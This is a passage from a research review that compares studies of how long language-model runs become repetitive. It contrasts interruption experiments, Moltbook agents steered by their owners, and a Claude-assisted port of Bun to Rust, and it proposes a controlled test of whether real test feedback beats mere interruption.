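The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The 30 rounds between Kong and colleagues' interruptions can contain 18,000 tokens even without the reactions, since three copies write up to 200 tokens each per round. Their interruptions could therefore be 60 times as far apart as Ono Filho's. When Ono Filho interrupted only every 900 tokens, surprise fell from 3.2 just after the interruption to 2.0 about 750 tokens later, not far above the 1.6 for the penalty alone. An effect that fades this quickly would barely change Kong and colleagues' averages. Their inserted passages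 also never entered the copies' stored memory.

Suggesting new subjects did not lead to better solutions in a test with measurable results, where the model wrote Python rules for packing items into as few bins as possible. With a new suggestion from the software every 300 tokens, the model produced 5.1 distinct working rules per run, compared with 1.8 without suggestions, but its best rule was no better. The researcher scored the rules only afterward, so the model had no information about which attempts were worth developing.

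### Runs with feedback from people and tests

AI agents can become repetitive even when people steer them. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, studied Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and their human owners configure and steer them. Among 30,076 regularly active agents, individual agents' output tended to become less varied over the weeks, and different agents' output became slightly more alike. A minority stayed varied, and in interviews and a survey, owners of such agents described supplying unusual material and changing it when the output became repetitive. Intervening more often did not by itself distinguish them from other owners. This fits Ono Filho's finding that the content of an interruption matters more than the break itself. However, Lai and colleagues interviewed only 11 owners and did not assign owners to different ways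 of steering their agents, so other differences between owners could explain the result.

Long programming tasks can get more specific feedback. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to move Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check both versions. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Sumner recalls that a high percentage of the tests started passing within a few days. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the output for problems and prompting Claude to change the process when something went wrong. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of its model.

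A failed test gives the model a fact about the code that its text may not contain, and the model can respond to it in the next step. The contrast with the closed conversations suggests that a run does not stop adding information just because it is long, and that the most useful input depends on what the model has just done, unlike an unrelated passage every 30 rounds.

This comparison is uncontrolled because the models, instructions and goals all differed, and a skilled programmer supervised the port. The studies also measured success differently, and the closed conversations had no tests to pass. Nobody has published within-run distances for the Bun project, and they might well be low, since a port applies the same kind of translation to file after file. A successful port is also more likely to be written up than one that got stuck repeating itself.

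Feedback also does not always prevent loops. Agents often looped in both the CodeGym and lockbox experiments, although every action returned a result.

A fairer test would give one model the same programming task several times, with the same token limit and no human help. Some runs would get real test results, some would get none, and some would get results from an unrelated program. If unrelated results helped as much as real ones, the benefit would come from interruption. If only the runs with real results kept making progress, the benefit would come from information about the task.
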